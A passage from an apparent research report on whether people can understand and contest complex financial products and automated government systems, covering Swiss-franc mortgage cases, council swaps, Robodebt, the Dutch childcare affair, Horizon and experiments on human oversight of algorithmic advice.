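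They found that each additional feature went with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher. To estimate the banks' margins, they took 141 products linked to the same stock index and subtracted what it would cost a bank to cover its promises from the price of each product. The margin averaged 0.76% a year before disclosed fees, and each additional feature added 0.34 points. On a five-year investment of €10,000, one more feature meant about €170 more for the bank. Among some 5,300 products that had already matured, each additional feature went with a return about 0.4 points a year lower.

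This can last because buyers can't easily compare the products. If two banks offer ordinary deposits at 3% and 3.5%, anyone can see which is better, and the first bank has to raise its rate or lose customers. If each bank offers a different formula, buyers will tend to compare the headline rates, and a bank can raise its headline rate by adding a condition that makes the best case less likely. A plain product at a fair price would look worse in comparison. Buyers also learn slowly, since the average product ran for more than four years and each had its own formula. The names were little help, and 18% of the products sold in France had names that suggested security, using words such as "Serenity" and "Guarantee".

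A more innocent explanation is that banks may design complex products because customers want combinations of risk and return that simple ones cannot provide. Célérier and Vallée accept that this could explain the rise in complexity and its link with risk. But they argue that it does not explain the higher margins, or why banks sold more complex products when interest rates were low and savers were disappointed with ordinary deposits. Savings banks, whose customers were mostly rural or had low to middle incomes, also sold more complex products than commercial banks did, although one would expect customers who wanted elaborate combinations of risk to be wealthier.

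The evidence on margins comes from products issued in only two months, in 2009 and 2010. The margin also has to pay the staff who design and sell the product, which may cost more when the product is complicated. Célérier and Vallée studied the products and did not test whether buyers understood Jayanne 4, so the claim that complexity worked by confusing people is an inference from prices.

Even so, the study weakens the hope that people will catch up once an institution has had time to settle. Simple products lost ground between 2002 and 2010, even as buyers and sellers gained experience, which suggests that complexity was not only a side effect of a new market. A clearer form would also help less than it did with mortgages if the seller can respond by inventing another feature. Courts later faced similar questions about what a seller must explain, most prominently in cases over foreign-currency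 mortgages.

### Greedy people or a fragile system

None of these studies asked people how the financial system works, but psychologists came closer after 2008 by asking what had caused the crisis. For *Human foibles or systemic failure*, Leiser, Bourgeois-Gironde and Benita (2010) collected 1,707 online questionnaires from volunteers in France, the United States, Russia, Germany, Israel and sub-Saharan Africa. Respondents rated how much each of a long list of factors had contributed to the crisis.

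The answers fell into two broad patterns. In one, respondents saw the economy as made up of individuals and thought the crisis happened because some of them were greedy, stupid or short-sighted. In the other, they saw the economy as a complex system that moves in cycles and sometimes breaks down. The first view had more support.

A follow-up with 2,245 respondents, *Differing conceptions of the causes of the economic crisis* (Leiser, Benita and Bourgeois-Gironde, 2016), examined who held each view. People in Russia, Turkey and Hong Kong were more likely than people in Western countries to blame individuals rather than the system. So were people who had not studied economics and people whom the crisis had hurt, compared with those who had studied it or had not been hurt.

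Leiser and colleagues treat the focus on individuals as a sign of poor understanding, since the crisis arose from many decisions whose combined effect nobody intended. They are partly right. A bank can fail because other banks are selling the same assets, even if all its employees are honest and careful. Someone who explains every failure by greed will miss this and may expect that replacing a few bankers would prevent the next crisis.

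But blaming people is not always a mistake. The majority of the official American inquiry blamed regulators, and would have disagreed with a statement on the "system" side of the questionnaire that no one could have prevented the crisis because the economic system was too complex. A person who had lost her job and blamed the banks for pushing unreasonable loans may have been closer to the evidence than an economics graduate who thought such things happen in cycles. The graduate had also suffered less, and so had less reason to look for someone responsible.

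The questionnaire also could not show whether people knew which individuals were responsible. "The greed of key economic players" might mean mortgage brokers, the heads of investment banks or the ratings agencies that called bad securities safe. Blaming greed in general falls short of attribution, and it leaves a borrower no better able to contest anything than the Russians who blamed a hidden plot.

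The samples are also weak. The respondents were volunteers who found the survey online. In the larger study, their average age was 32, and more than a third of those who gave an occupation were students. The division into two views also depends partly on the questions. In *Attributing and Managing the Crisis*, Papastamou and colleagues asked 1,806 adults in France, Greece and Italy about the causes of the crisis, and the answers formed six groups, including overconsumption, a planned conspiracy and the weakness of the political system.

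Researchers therefore know a fair amount about whether people understand their loans and very little about whether they understand the system behind them. A borrower could have answered every question in the Federal Trade Commission's experiment correctly and still have been as lost as Nicolle Bradbury when the loan was sold, because none of the questions was about who would own it. To find out how closely the two kinds of understanding are related, researchers would have to test the same borrowers on both, using factual questions about the system, such as who loses money when a borrower whose mortgage has been pooled with others stops paying, and which company can agree to new terms.

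## What courts and inquiries found about loans that borrowers could not understand

People can challenge a loan in court even if they would fail a test on it. Court records and official inquiries therefore help show whether borrowers could contest loans they had not understood, how they could do so, and how long it took, none of which quizzes can measure.

### Borrowing in Swiss francs

In the 2000s, hundreds of thousands of Poles took out mortgages tied to the Swiss franc because franc interest rates were low, according to Notes from Poland's *Top EU court shifts foreign currency loan decision to Polish judges* (2021). Many Hungarians did the same. Borrowers in both countries usually received and repaid the loans in their own currency, but the bank counted the debt in francs.

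Suppose a couple borrowed 300,000 zloty when a franc cost 2 zloty, and so owed 150,000 francs. If the franc then rose to 4 zloty, they would owe 600,000 zloty, ignoring any repayments. The table also shows their monthly payment on a 30-year loan, using invented interest rates of 3.5% for francs and 6.5% for zloty.

| Loan | Monthly payment (zloty) | Debt before repayments (zloty) |
|---|---|---|
| In zloty | 1,896 | 300,000 |
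| In francs, at 2 zloty to the franc | 1,347 | 300,000 |
| In francs, at 2.82 | 1,899 | 423,000 |
| In francs, at 4 | 2,694 | 600,000 |

The franc had to rise by about 41% before the monthly payment on a franc loan exceeded that on a zloty loan. A couple who expected exchange rates to move by a few per cent could reasonably choose the franc loan. But any rise in the franc increased their debt in zlotys, so they could end up owing more than their home was worth. The franc rose sharply after the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2015, when the Swiss central bank stopped holding it down against the euro. Swiss interest rates fell in the same years, which reduced the payments somewhat but not the debt.

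Many of the contracts also imposed a smaller cost, because the bank converted the loan into francs at its buying rate and the repayments at its higher selling rate. If it bought francs at 2 zloty and sold them at 2.10, a couple who borrowed 300,000 zloty and repaid everything the next day would need 315,000. Borrowers' breakthrough in court came from the clauses about this gap, even though the gap cost the couple only 5% and the rise in the franc could double their debt.

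### What a borrower must be able to foresee

Árpád Kásler and Hajnalka Káslerné Rábai borrowed 14.4 million forints from a Hungarian bank in May 2008. The bank converted the loan into a debt of 94,240.84 francs at its buying rate. The couple sued over the clause that let the bank calculate each instalment at its selling rate, and two Hungarian courts agreed with them. The second court said the bank had never supplied any francs, so it had provided no currency service to charge for. The bank appealed to Hungary's supreme court, which asked the European Union's Court of Justice how to apply a 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts.

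Under the directive, a court can strike out a term that the consumer did not negotiate if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against her. Courts may not review the main subject of the contract or whether the price is fair, as long as those terms are in "plain intelligible language". If plain language meant only correct grammar, a bank could protect almost any core term from review by writing it in clear sentences.

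In *Árpád Kásler and Hajnalka Káslerné Rábai v OTP Jelzálogbank Zrt* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading. It held that a contract must explain how the conversion works and how it relates to the terms on paying out the loan, so that the borrower can judge, "on the basis of clear, intelligible criteria, the economic consequences" for her. National judges apply this test to an imaginary average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and they also consider the bank's advertising and what it told the customer. That consumer should know that the two exchange rates differ and be able to assess what the difference could cost her.

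This is a demanding standard, since even with the Federal Trade Commission's improved form, many people could not tell which of two simpler loans was cheaper. But the judges were assessing the bank's explanation rather than the couple's knowledge. A currency trader and a pensioner who signed the same contract after the same sales talk could both win, so a ruling for the borrower is evidence that the bank explained the contract badly, but the borrower may still have understood it.

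The Court later applied the test to the exchange risk itself. According to Scottish Legal News' *CJEU*, it ruled in a Romanian case that the duty to repay in a foreign currency was part of the main subject of the contract, so courts could review its fairness only if the bank had not explained it plainly. In another ruling, reported in TVN24's *CJEU issues ruling regarding loans denominated in foreign currency*, the Court held that a bank does not explain the risk properly if it assumes that the exchange rate will stay stable. It also held that no time limit for reclaiming payments can run against a borrower who does not know that the term is unfair. Many borrowers discover their misunderstanding only when they lose money, which may be years after signing.

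Striking out the unfair term would have left no exchange rate for calculating the instalments. If the contract had collapsed, the Káslers would have had to repay the whole balance at once. The Court therefore allowed Hungarian judges to replace the term with a default rule from national law. Under the Hungarian civil code's rule for converting foreign-currency debts, the couple could avoid paying the gap between the two rates but would still owe francs.

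Hungary's parliament then passed laws that removed some unfair terms and converted the debts into forints but left borrowers with the loss from the franc's rise, according to a Court press release republished by riskcompliance.biz. The laws also barred borrowers from having such contracts cancelled retroactively. Zsuzsanna Dunai, who had borrowed in May 2007, challenged this restriction. In March 2019, nearly twelve years after she signed, the Court ruled that cancellation must be possible if a contract cannot continue without the unfair term, according to its press release *Judgment in Case C-118/17* (2019).

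### Why Polish borrowers went to court

Kamil and Justyna Dziubak took out a franc-linked mortgage from Raiffeisen in 2008. The bank converted the loan and instalments using its own exchange-rate tables, so it could set the rates itself, according to the consumer-law blog post *CJEU in Dziubak (C-260/18)* (2019). The couple asked a Warsaw court to declare the whole contract invalid.

Polish judges could not copy the Hungarian solution. They proposed to replace the unfair terms using general provisions under which equity and established custom fill gaps in contracts. In October 2019, the Court of Justice ruled that these provisions could not be used this way, because Poland's legislature had apparently never assessed whether they struck a fair balance in such contracts. If Polish law did not allow the loan to continue without the unfair terms, a Polish court could annul it, unless the borrower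 preferred to keep it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-260/18*, 2019). Polish borrowers gained a stronger remedy than the Káslers because their civil code had no suitable default rule.

Suppose the couple who borrowed 300,000 zloty paid an average of 2,000 a month for eleven years, or 264,000 in all. Under the contract, they would still owe about 112,000 francs, or 448,000 zloty at 4 zloty to the franc. If a court annulled the contract, each side would return what it had received, so the couple would owe the bank a net 36,000 zloty.

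The head of the Polish Bank Association welcomed later rulings that borrowers must return the capital, calling them "the end of the dream of free apartments", according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Banks hail Swiss ruling*. The couple in the example would not get a free apartment, but they would have borrowed 300,000 zloty for eleven years without interest. A neighbour who had cautiously borrowed in zloty would still have to pay 6.5%. The remedy therefore did much more than undo the harm from the gap between two exchange rates. Its supporters can reply that banks would keep using unfair terms if they risked only a small correction.

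Polish courts received 2,021 new loan cases in the first half of 2019, according to the Daily Times. Notes from Poland reported that after the Dziubak ruling, the number of cases rose by more than 30,000 in 2020, and that borrowers won over 90% of the time. Borrowers, or their lawyers, had learned that such cases could be won. Their understanding of the contracts is unlikely to have improved so much within a year.

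By mid-2025, Polish banks and borrowers had reached about 156,000 settlements, some 35,000 of them after the borrower had sued. Banks' legal costs and provisions had reached about 100 billion zloty, including 60 billion still set aside for the future, according to the Polish central bank's *Raport o stabilnosci systemu finansowego* (2025). The number of loans in dispute peaked at 168,900 in September 2024 and fell to 139,000 by the end of 2025, according to the Polish financial regulator's *Informacja o sytuacji sektora bankowego 2025*.

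Justice ministry figures are higher, probably because one loan can lead to several cases, for instance when a bank sues separately to get its capital back. According to *Swiss Franc Mortgage Cases Decline* (2026), courts received 94,233 cases in 2025 and resolved 127,528, which left 170,766 pending. By mid-2026 the number pending had fallen to 141,378, the sum of the first-instance cases and appeals reported in Rzeczpospolita's *Ustawa frankowa działa dwa miesiące* (2026). At that pace, the courts would finish in late 2028, twenty years after the Dziubaks signed their loan agreement.

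A law that took effect on 7 August 2026 is meant to speed up Polish court cases over franc loans. Borrowers who sue can now stop paying instalments automatically. Previously, they had to ask the court for permission in a separate procedure. Judges may also decide more cases without a hearing and take the parties' testimony in writing. Paweł Krekora, a judge in Poland's largest division for franc cases, told Rzeczpospolita that the automatic suspension had helped most. He said his colleagues rarely asked for written testimony because the paperwork took longer than a hearing. Rzeczpospolita's *Ustawa frankowa z podpisem prezydenta* (2026) reports that some borrowers said the law favoured banks, while the ministry official in charge of it called it neutral.

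### A council that bet on interest rates

Some public bodies have signed contracts that went badly wrong, even though they employ accountants and lawyers. In 1983 the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham began making interest-rate swaps. In a swap, two parties exchange interest payments on an imaginary loan. One pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that follows the market. On £10 million, a council that received a fixed 10% and paid a market rate of 7.5% would gain £250,000 a year. If the market rate rose to 15%, the council would lose £500,000 a year.

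British interest rates rose from about 7.5% to 15% between May 1988 and October 1989. By then the council had made swaps on imaginary loans totalling about £6 billion, although its real debts were only about £390 million. Most of the swaps therefore cannot have protected it against changes in its own interest bill.

Anthony Hazell, the auditor of the council's accounts, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that councils had no power to make them. A council may do only what Parliament authorizes, and Parliament had not authorized swaps. The ruling did not depend on whether councillors had understood the contracts, or on whether local residents, who would have had to pay for the losses, understood them or even knew about them.

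The ruling also covered councils that had used swaps cautiously to limit the risk on real debts. Banks lost several hundred million pounds because they could no longer collect what councils owed them, and they spent years suing to recover what they had already paid out. One council, Islington, had received £2.5 million from a German bank at the start of a swap in 1987. In 1996 the House of Lords confirmed that Islington had to repay the remaining £1.1 million or so, with interest. Upfront payments like this attracted councils whose spending the government had capped, because they provided money immediately and deferred the cost.

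### Loans that suited politicians

French local governments borrowed heavily through *structured loans*, whose interest rate depends on a formula. Suppose a town borrows €10 million at 3% a year, but the interest rate goes up if a euro buys fewer than 1.44 Swiss francs. The increase, in percentage points, is half the percentage by which 1.44 exceeds the exchange rate. If a euro buys only 1.20 francs, 1.44 is 20% higher, so the interest rate rises by 10 percentage points to 13%. The town's yearly interest bill goes from €300,000 to €1.3 million. These terms are invented, but many real loans worked in a similar way, with a low rate guaranteed for the first few years.

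In *The Political Economy of Financial Innovation*, Pérignon and Vallée (2017) asked why politicians chose such loans. They used data on the debts of large local governments and on the loans of Dexia, the bank that sold the most. Heavily indebted governments were more likely to take out the riskiest loans, and so were politicians in closely contested areas. Compared with governments that had no election at the time, those facing one signed more of these loans before the election than after it. Politicians also tended to copy their neighbours.

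Mayors signed more of these loans before elections than after. If they had only been confused by the formulas, the election should have made little difference. The timing suggests that many understood at least that the loan would be cheap now and expensive only later, perhaps under another mayor. It doesn't show what any particular mayor knew, and some may have trusted the bank or a neighbouring town. Célérier and Vallée found that banks earned more from complex products. Here the buyer could gain from complexity too, while the voters who would eventually pay had no part in the negotiation.

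A French parliamentary inquiry estimated in 2011 that local governments, hospitals and other public bodies owed about €19 billion in risky structured loans. Its chairman, Claude Bartolone, was also president of Seine-Saint-Denis, a département near Paris that had taken out such loans under his predecessors. The département was suing the bank Dexia, so he had good reason to stress the banks' responsibility.

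In February 2013, a court in Nanterre rejected Seine-Saint-Denis's main argument, that Dexia had sold it speculative loans without proper warnings. It still ruled for the département because the faxes that concluded the deals omitted the overall effective interest rate, which French law required. The court replaced the contracts' rates with the much lower rate set by law.

Hundreds of public bodies might have used the same argument. By then the French state had taken over much of Dexia's lending to them, so it stood to lose billions. In 2014 Parliament retroactively validated loans with this defect. The government also created a fund, eventually worth €3 billion, to help public bodies get out of the riskiest loans. Those that accepted the money had to give up their lawsuits, even though such suits had just begun to succeed.

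### Who owned the mortgage

An American borrower whose lender sold her loan might not be able to find out who owned the debt. Counties keep public records of mortgages, and lenders traditionally recorded each transfer there and paid a fee. In the 1990s, the mortgage industry set up a company called Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems (MERS) to avoid these filings and fees. Lenders named MERS in the county records as their representative. They could then sell the loan to one another repeatedly, and the only register of the sales was a private database that relied on its members' reports.

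By 2010 MERS was named in some 60 million mortgages. A borrower who looked up her loan found a company that had not lent her money and did not collect her payments. MERS had only a few dozen employees, so it let thousands of employees of its member firms sign documents as its officers. Its defenders argued, perhaps correctly, that it saved lenders money, that the county records had never been complete, and that borrowers could contact it to find out who was servicing their loan. But a borrower could know who collected her payments without knowing who had the right to take her house.

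Maine's highest court ruled in *Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems v. Saunders* (2010) that MERS could not foreclose there in its own name, because it had received only the right to record the mortgage.

The best-known ruling on proof of ownership came from Massachusetts, where lenders can foreclose without going to court. In July 2007, U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo, as trustees for pools of loans, auctioned the homes of Antonio Ibanez and of Mark and Tammy LaRace and bought the homes themselves. The following year, the banks asked a court to confirm that they owned the houses. The former owners did not respond at first, so the banks asked for a default judgment.

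Judge Keith Long of the state's Land Court examined the papers anyway. The document transferring the Ibanez mortgage to U.S. Bank was dated September 2008, fourteen months after the auction. In *U.S. Bank v. Ibanez* (2011), the state's highest court upheld his ruling that both sales were void. A concurring justice criticized the banks' "utter carelessness" in documenting their ownership.

The court required a lender to prove that it held the mortgage, or was acting for the holder, both when it announced the sale and when it carried it out. The lender needed a chain of written transfers from the original lender, but did not need to have recorded them with the county. The contract that set up a pool of loans could serve as a transfer if it identified the particular mortgage and the seller actually held that mortgage. A document that left the new owner's name blank was not enough, and neither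 was a transfer made after the sale.

The ruling did not cancel the borrowers' debts, and a lender with proper papers could foreclose again. The ruling also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Later in 2011, the same court ruled that a man who had bought a house after a defective foreclosure did not own it.

### Winning without mastering the product

Most of these rulings depended on something much simpler than the contract itself:

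| Case | Years from first contract to ruling | What decided it | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kásler | 6 | Whether the bank had explained its two exchange rates | Borrowers |
| Dziubak | 11 | Whether the loan could survive without the exchange-rate terms | Borrowers |
| Hazell | 7 | The council had no power to make swaps | Auditor |
| Seine-Saint-Denis | Several | A missing interest rate | Council |
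| Ibanez | 5 | A transfer dated after the auction | Judge |

None of the claimants had to master the product. The Kásler test came closest to making judges consider whether borrowers understood their loans, but even then they asked what the bank had explained. People can therefore contest an institution they do not understand if those who run it have broken a rule and somebody else can verify the breach. But compensation then depends on the mistake rather than the harm. A French town whose fax stated the correct rate could have suffered as much as Seine-Saint-Denis, but it could not have made the same argument.

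Auditors, lawyers and judges shared their knowledge of the rule, and Hazell and Long could also act when the people affected did nothing. Poland's Financial Ombudsman, a public office, answered borrowers' requests for help and published an analysis of the law on franc loans. But most borrowers who sued needed a lawyer, which was expensive. The borrowers' lawyers earned 14.5 billion zloty, according to a report, apparently by the University of Warsaw, cited in Interia Biznes' *Ochrona konsumentów stała się biznesem*.

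A Polish lawyer could use much the same argument for thousands of clients, because banks had used similar terms in all their franc contracts. The Americans' victories were harder to repeat, because one lender's late transfer did not prove that another lender's papers were defective. Somebody had to check each file, and many of the borrowers could not easily pay for that because lack of money was what had got them into trouble.

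Court records overrepresent people who sued, and Poland is unusual in having figures that show how much. *Swiss Franc Mortgage Cases Decline* reports that in mid-2023, 31% of franc loans were in litigation, banks and borrowers had settled another 19%, and half were in neither group. Two years later, only about 10% were in neither group. Cox estimates that far fewer borrowers in Maine contested their foreclosures, so the American rulings probably reveal much less about the typical borrower. Even the Polish figures seem to leave out most people who had already repaid their loans, including any who sold their homes at a loss before 2019 because they did not know they could sue.

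## What inquiries and experiments show about human oversight of automated government

People who get a demand for money from an automated government system usually have no contract that a lawyer could search for a broken rule, as Polish borrowers did, and they may not know that a computer produced the demand. Official inquiries have closely examined three such systems, in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. All three were simple compared with modern AI. The Australian system mostly divided yearly incomes by the number of fortnights, the British one was accounting software with bugs, and the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out suspicious applications that was crude by today's standards. We can learn little from these cases about the errors modern AI makes, but a good deal about what people do when they are supposed to check a machine.

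### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on what they earned in it. From 2015, under a scheme people called Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared these figures with the yearly earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, officials, and later a computer program, spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, often the whole year. The department then demanded repayment of any benefit above what the person would have been due on that average income, and could add a 10% penalty.

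Suppose a woman earns $26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefit from January to June, the second half of the Australian tax year. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her income is $1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, the table assumes a full benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

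| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $50 |
| False overpayment | none | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, although she received exactly what the law allowed.

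Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Uneven earnings like hers were common. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, reported on the website Austaxpolicy that fewer than one in ten recipients with earnings had a stable income over a tax year. Among those on youth payments, fewer than 3% did.

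In late 2014, before anyone had received a letter, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefit policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law. That same year, Human Services found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount its staff got by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Officials then removed the word "averaging" from the proposal, and in March 2015 ministers approved a version stating that the way Human Services assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

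Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, worked out the problem from the files on her desk. In early 2016 she began writing to her supervisor and a help desk about it, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired in mid-2017, The Canberra Times reported.

The people who got the letters had much less information. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. The department asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, though its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many people logged on and correctly confirmed the yearly figure without being warned that the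 department would average it and bill them. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to charge 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The tribunal ruled against income averaging in at least 424 cases, according to the minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. His party had opposed the scheme, but he was citing the royal commission. There was about one such ruling for every 900 people who later got refunds. The department corrected each winner's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. An appeal would have made the rulings public, but the department did not appeal, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. The official who ran the department's internal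 reviews admitted she had never read one of the most important rulings, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, unintentionally made things worse. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Ombudsman looked into it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law, and Human Services restarted it. For the next two years, ministers cited his report when answering critics. The commission did not refer the deputy secretary for prosecution, because key admissions the official had made to it were not admissible in a criminal court.

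In 2018 outside solicitors wrote a draft opinion that averaging was not allowed, and Social Services left it as a draft. Two Federal Court cases finally led the government to change course. When Madeleine Masterton sued, the government's lawyers advised that it could not defend the debt, so Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, who confirmed in September 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. That November the government conceded the second case, Amato's, and stopped relying on averaging alone, five years after the first legal warning.

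The Australian government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and settled a class action for $112 million. The royal commission later uncovered documents that the settlement had not taken into account, so the lawyers reopened it. In June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The company that funded the class action appealed in August over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). Parliament has since passed a law to protect the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026), which are due before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The government had expected the package that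 included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion, but SBS News puts the cost at more than $2.4 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays most of the childcare costs of working parents, who must pay the rest. A family with costs of €10,000 and an allowance of 80% receives €8,000 and should pay €2,000. For years, if the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,900, the tax authority demanded the whole €8,000 back. A proportionate rule would have cut the allowance to 80% of €9,900 and asked them for €80.

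From 2013 a statistical model scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who checked a file did not know why it had a high score. This made the check a weak safeguard, since the official could hardly judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. But the model only chose whom to check. The ruinous debts came from the officials' reading of the law, and they would have been just as large if officials had chosen the families at random.

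Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency in Eindhoven, was one of the first outsiders to notice. In 2014 the tax authority stopped the allowances of about 300 parents who used the agency. She complained and appealed, and found that officials were withholding documents from the families' files. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had treated these parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that year.

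Parents lost their appeals because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed with the tax authority that the law required all or nothing. The court reversed that interpretation in October 2019. The statute had not changed, so the strict reading had never been as unavoidable as officials claimed. By then González Pérez had allies in two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and in reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, who showed that the families' separate troubles had one cause. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

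The government promised each victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many had lost jobs, homes or marriages. These losses are hard to value in money, and the government expected to be settling claims until at least 2027.

### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. Horizon sometimes created false shortfalls. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Scotland tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to another branch. The screen froze, she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving her with an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

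About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of the Post Office's Horizon software, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office, which could prosecute without going through the police, brought many of the cases itself.

Alan Bates, who ran a Post Office branch in Llandudno, Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000. He refused to pay, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Others found it harder to refuse. The helpline told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, hoping to avoid prison. They knew their own books well enough to suspect the software, but they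 could not prove it was at fault from a single branch.

Bates found other subpostmasters, and in 2019 he and 554 fellow claimants won in the High Court. The court ruled that December that earlier versions of Horizon had been unreliable. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. After a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry in January 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

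The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims*. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chairman, Railton, put compensation at more than £1.2 billion for 9,100 people, an average of about £132,000 each, and said its main scheme would take no new claims after 31 January 2026. Williams (2026) explained in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still working on the rest of his report in July 2026. The police are waiting for it before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

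### Why such simple faults lasted so long

| | Early warning | What ended the dispute | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, 2014 | Government concession, November 2019 | 5 |
| Dutch allowances | Parents' lawyer, 2014 | Council of State ruling, October 2019 | 5 |
| Horizon | Subpostmaster, 2000 | High Court ruling, December 2019 | 19 |

The Australian and Dutch faults were simple enough to explain to a minister in five minutes. Complexity did more harm in Britain, where finding a particular bug took experts and access to Fujitsu's records. But even without finding the bug, anyone could have noticed that hundreds of previously honest people had apparently started stealing after getting the same software. In all three countries, some people understood what was wrong years before anything changed, but they could not make anyone stop.

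Appeals also tended to treat each case as a separate dispute. A tribunal could cancel one Australian's debt without changing the rule that had produced it, just as one American borrower's victory over a late transfer did not help other borrowers. The subpostmasters and the Dutch parents made progress once someone had collected their cases. In Australia two litigants were enough, but they sued in a court whose rulings the government could not quietly ignore.

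Like the three historical transitions, these cases are well documented because they went badly, so we cannot use them to estimate how often oversight fails. The inquiries were also conducted with hindsight, and a new government set up the Australian one to examine its opponents' policy. But the emails and legal advice that the inquiries published would be damning no matter who had asked for them.

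More capable AI might have prevented some of this. *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Point, says that even an early version of ChatGPT could spot the flaw in Robodebt. But the department's lawyers could spot it too, and that did not change the outcome.

### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Many laws now require a person to check an automated decision before it takes effect. This check helps only if people notice when the system is wrong. Researchers can test whether they do by deliberately giving them bad automated advice.

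Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people trust machines too much. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction about each teacher, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, either in two samples of the public (605 and 904 people) or in one of 1,345 civil servants. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who accepts bad advice from experts and machines equally often is still a poor check on a machine.

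In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a teacher's ethnic group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare affair, then fresh in the news, had made officials more careful. If they are right, officials may become less careful over time.

In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a larger test of discrimination, in which 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory system just as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule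 the AI.

Oversight is difficult partly because most overseers see one decision at a time. Colleen Taylor could find an averaging error in a single file by comparing it with the person's payslips. But a recruiter who rejects one woman on the AI's advice cannot tell whether the AI would have recommended a man with the same record. Someone has to compare hundreds of decisions to find that out.

The timing of automated advice matters too. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in invented criminal cases with the help of a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Its mistakes harmed people's judgments more when they saw the advice before judging the case themselves than when they saw it afterwards. Offices usually show the advice first because that saves time.

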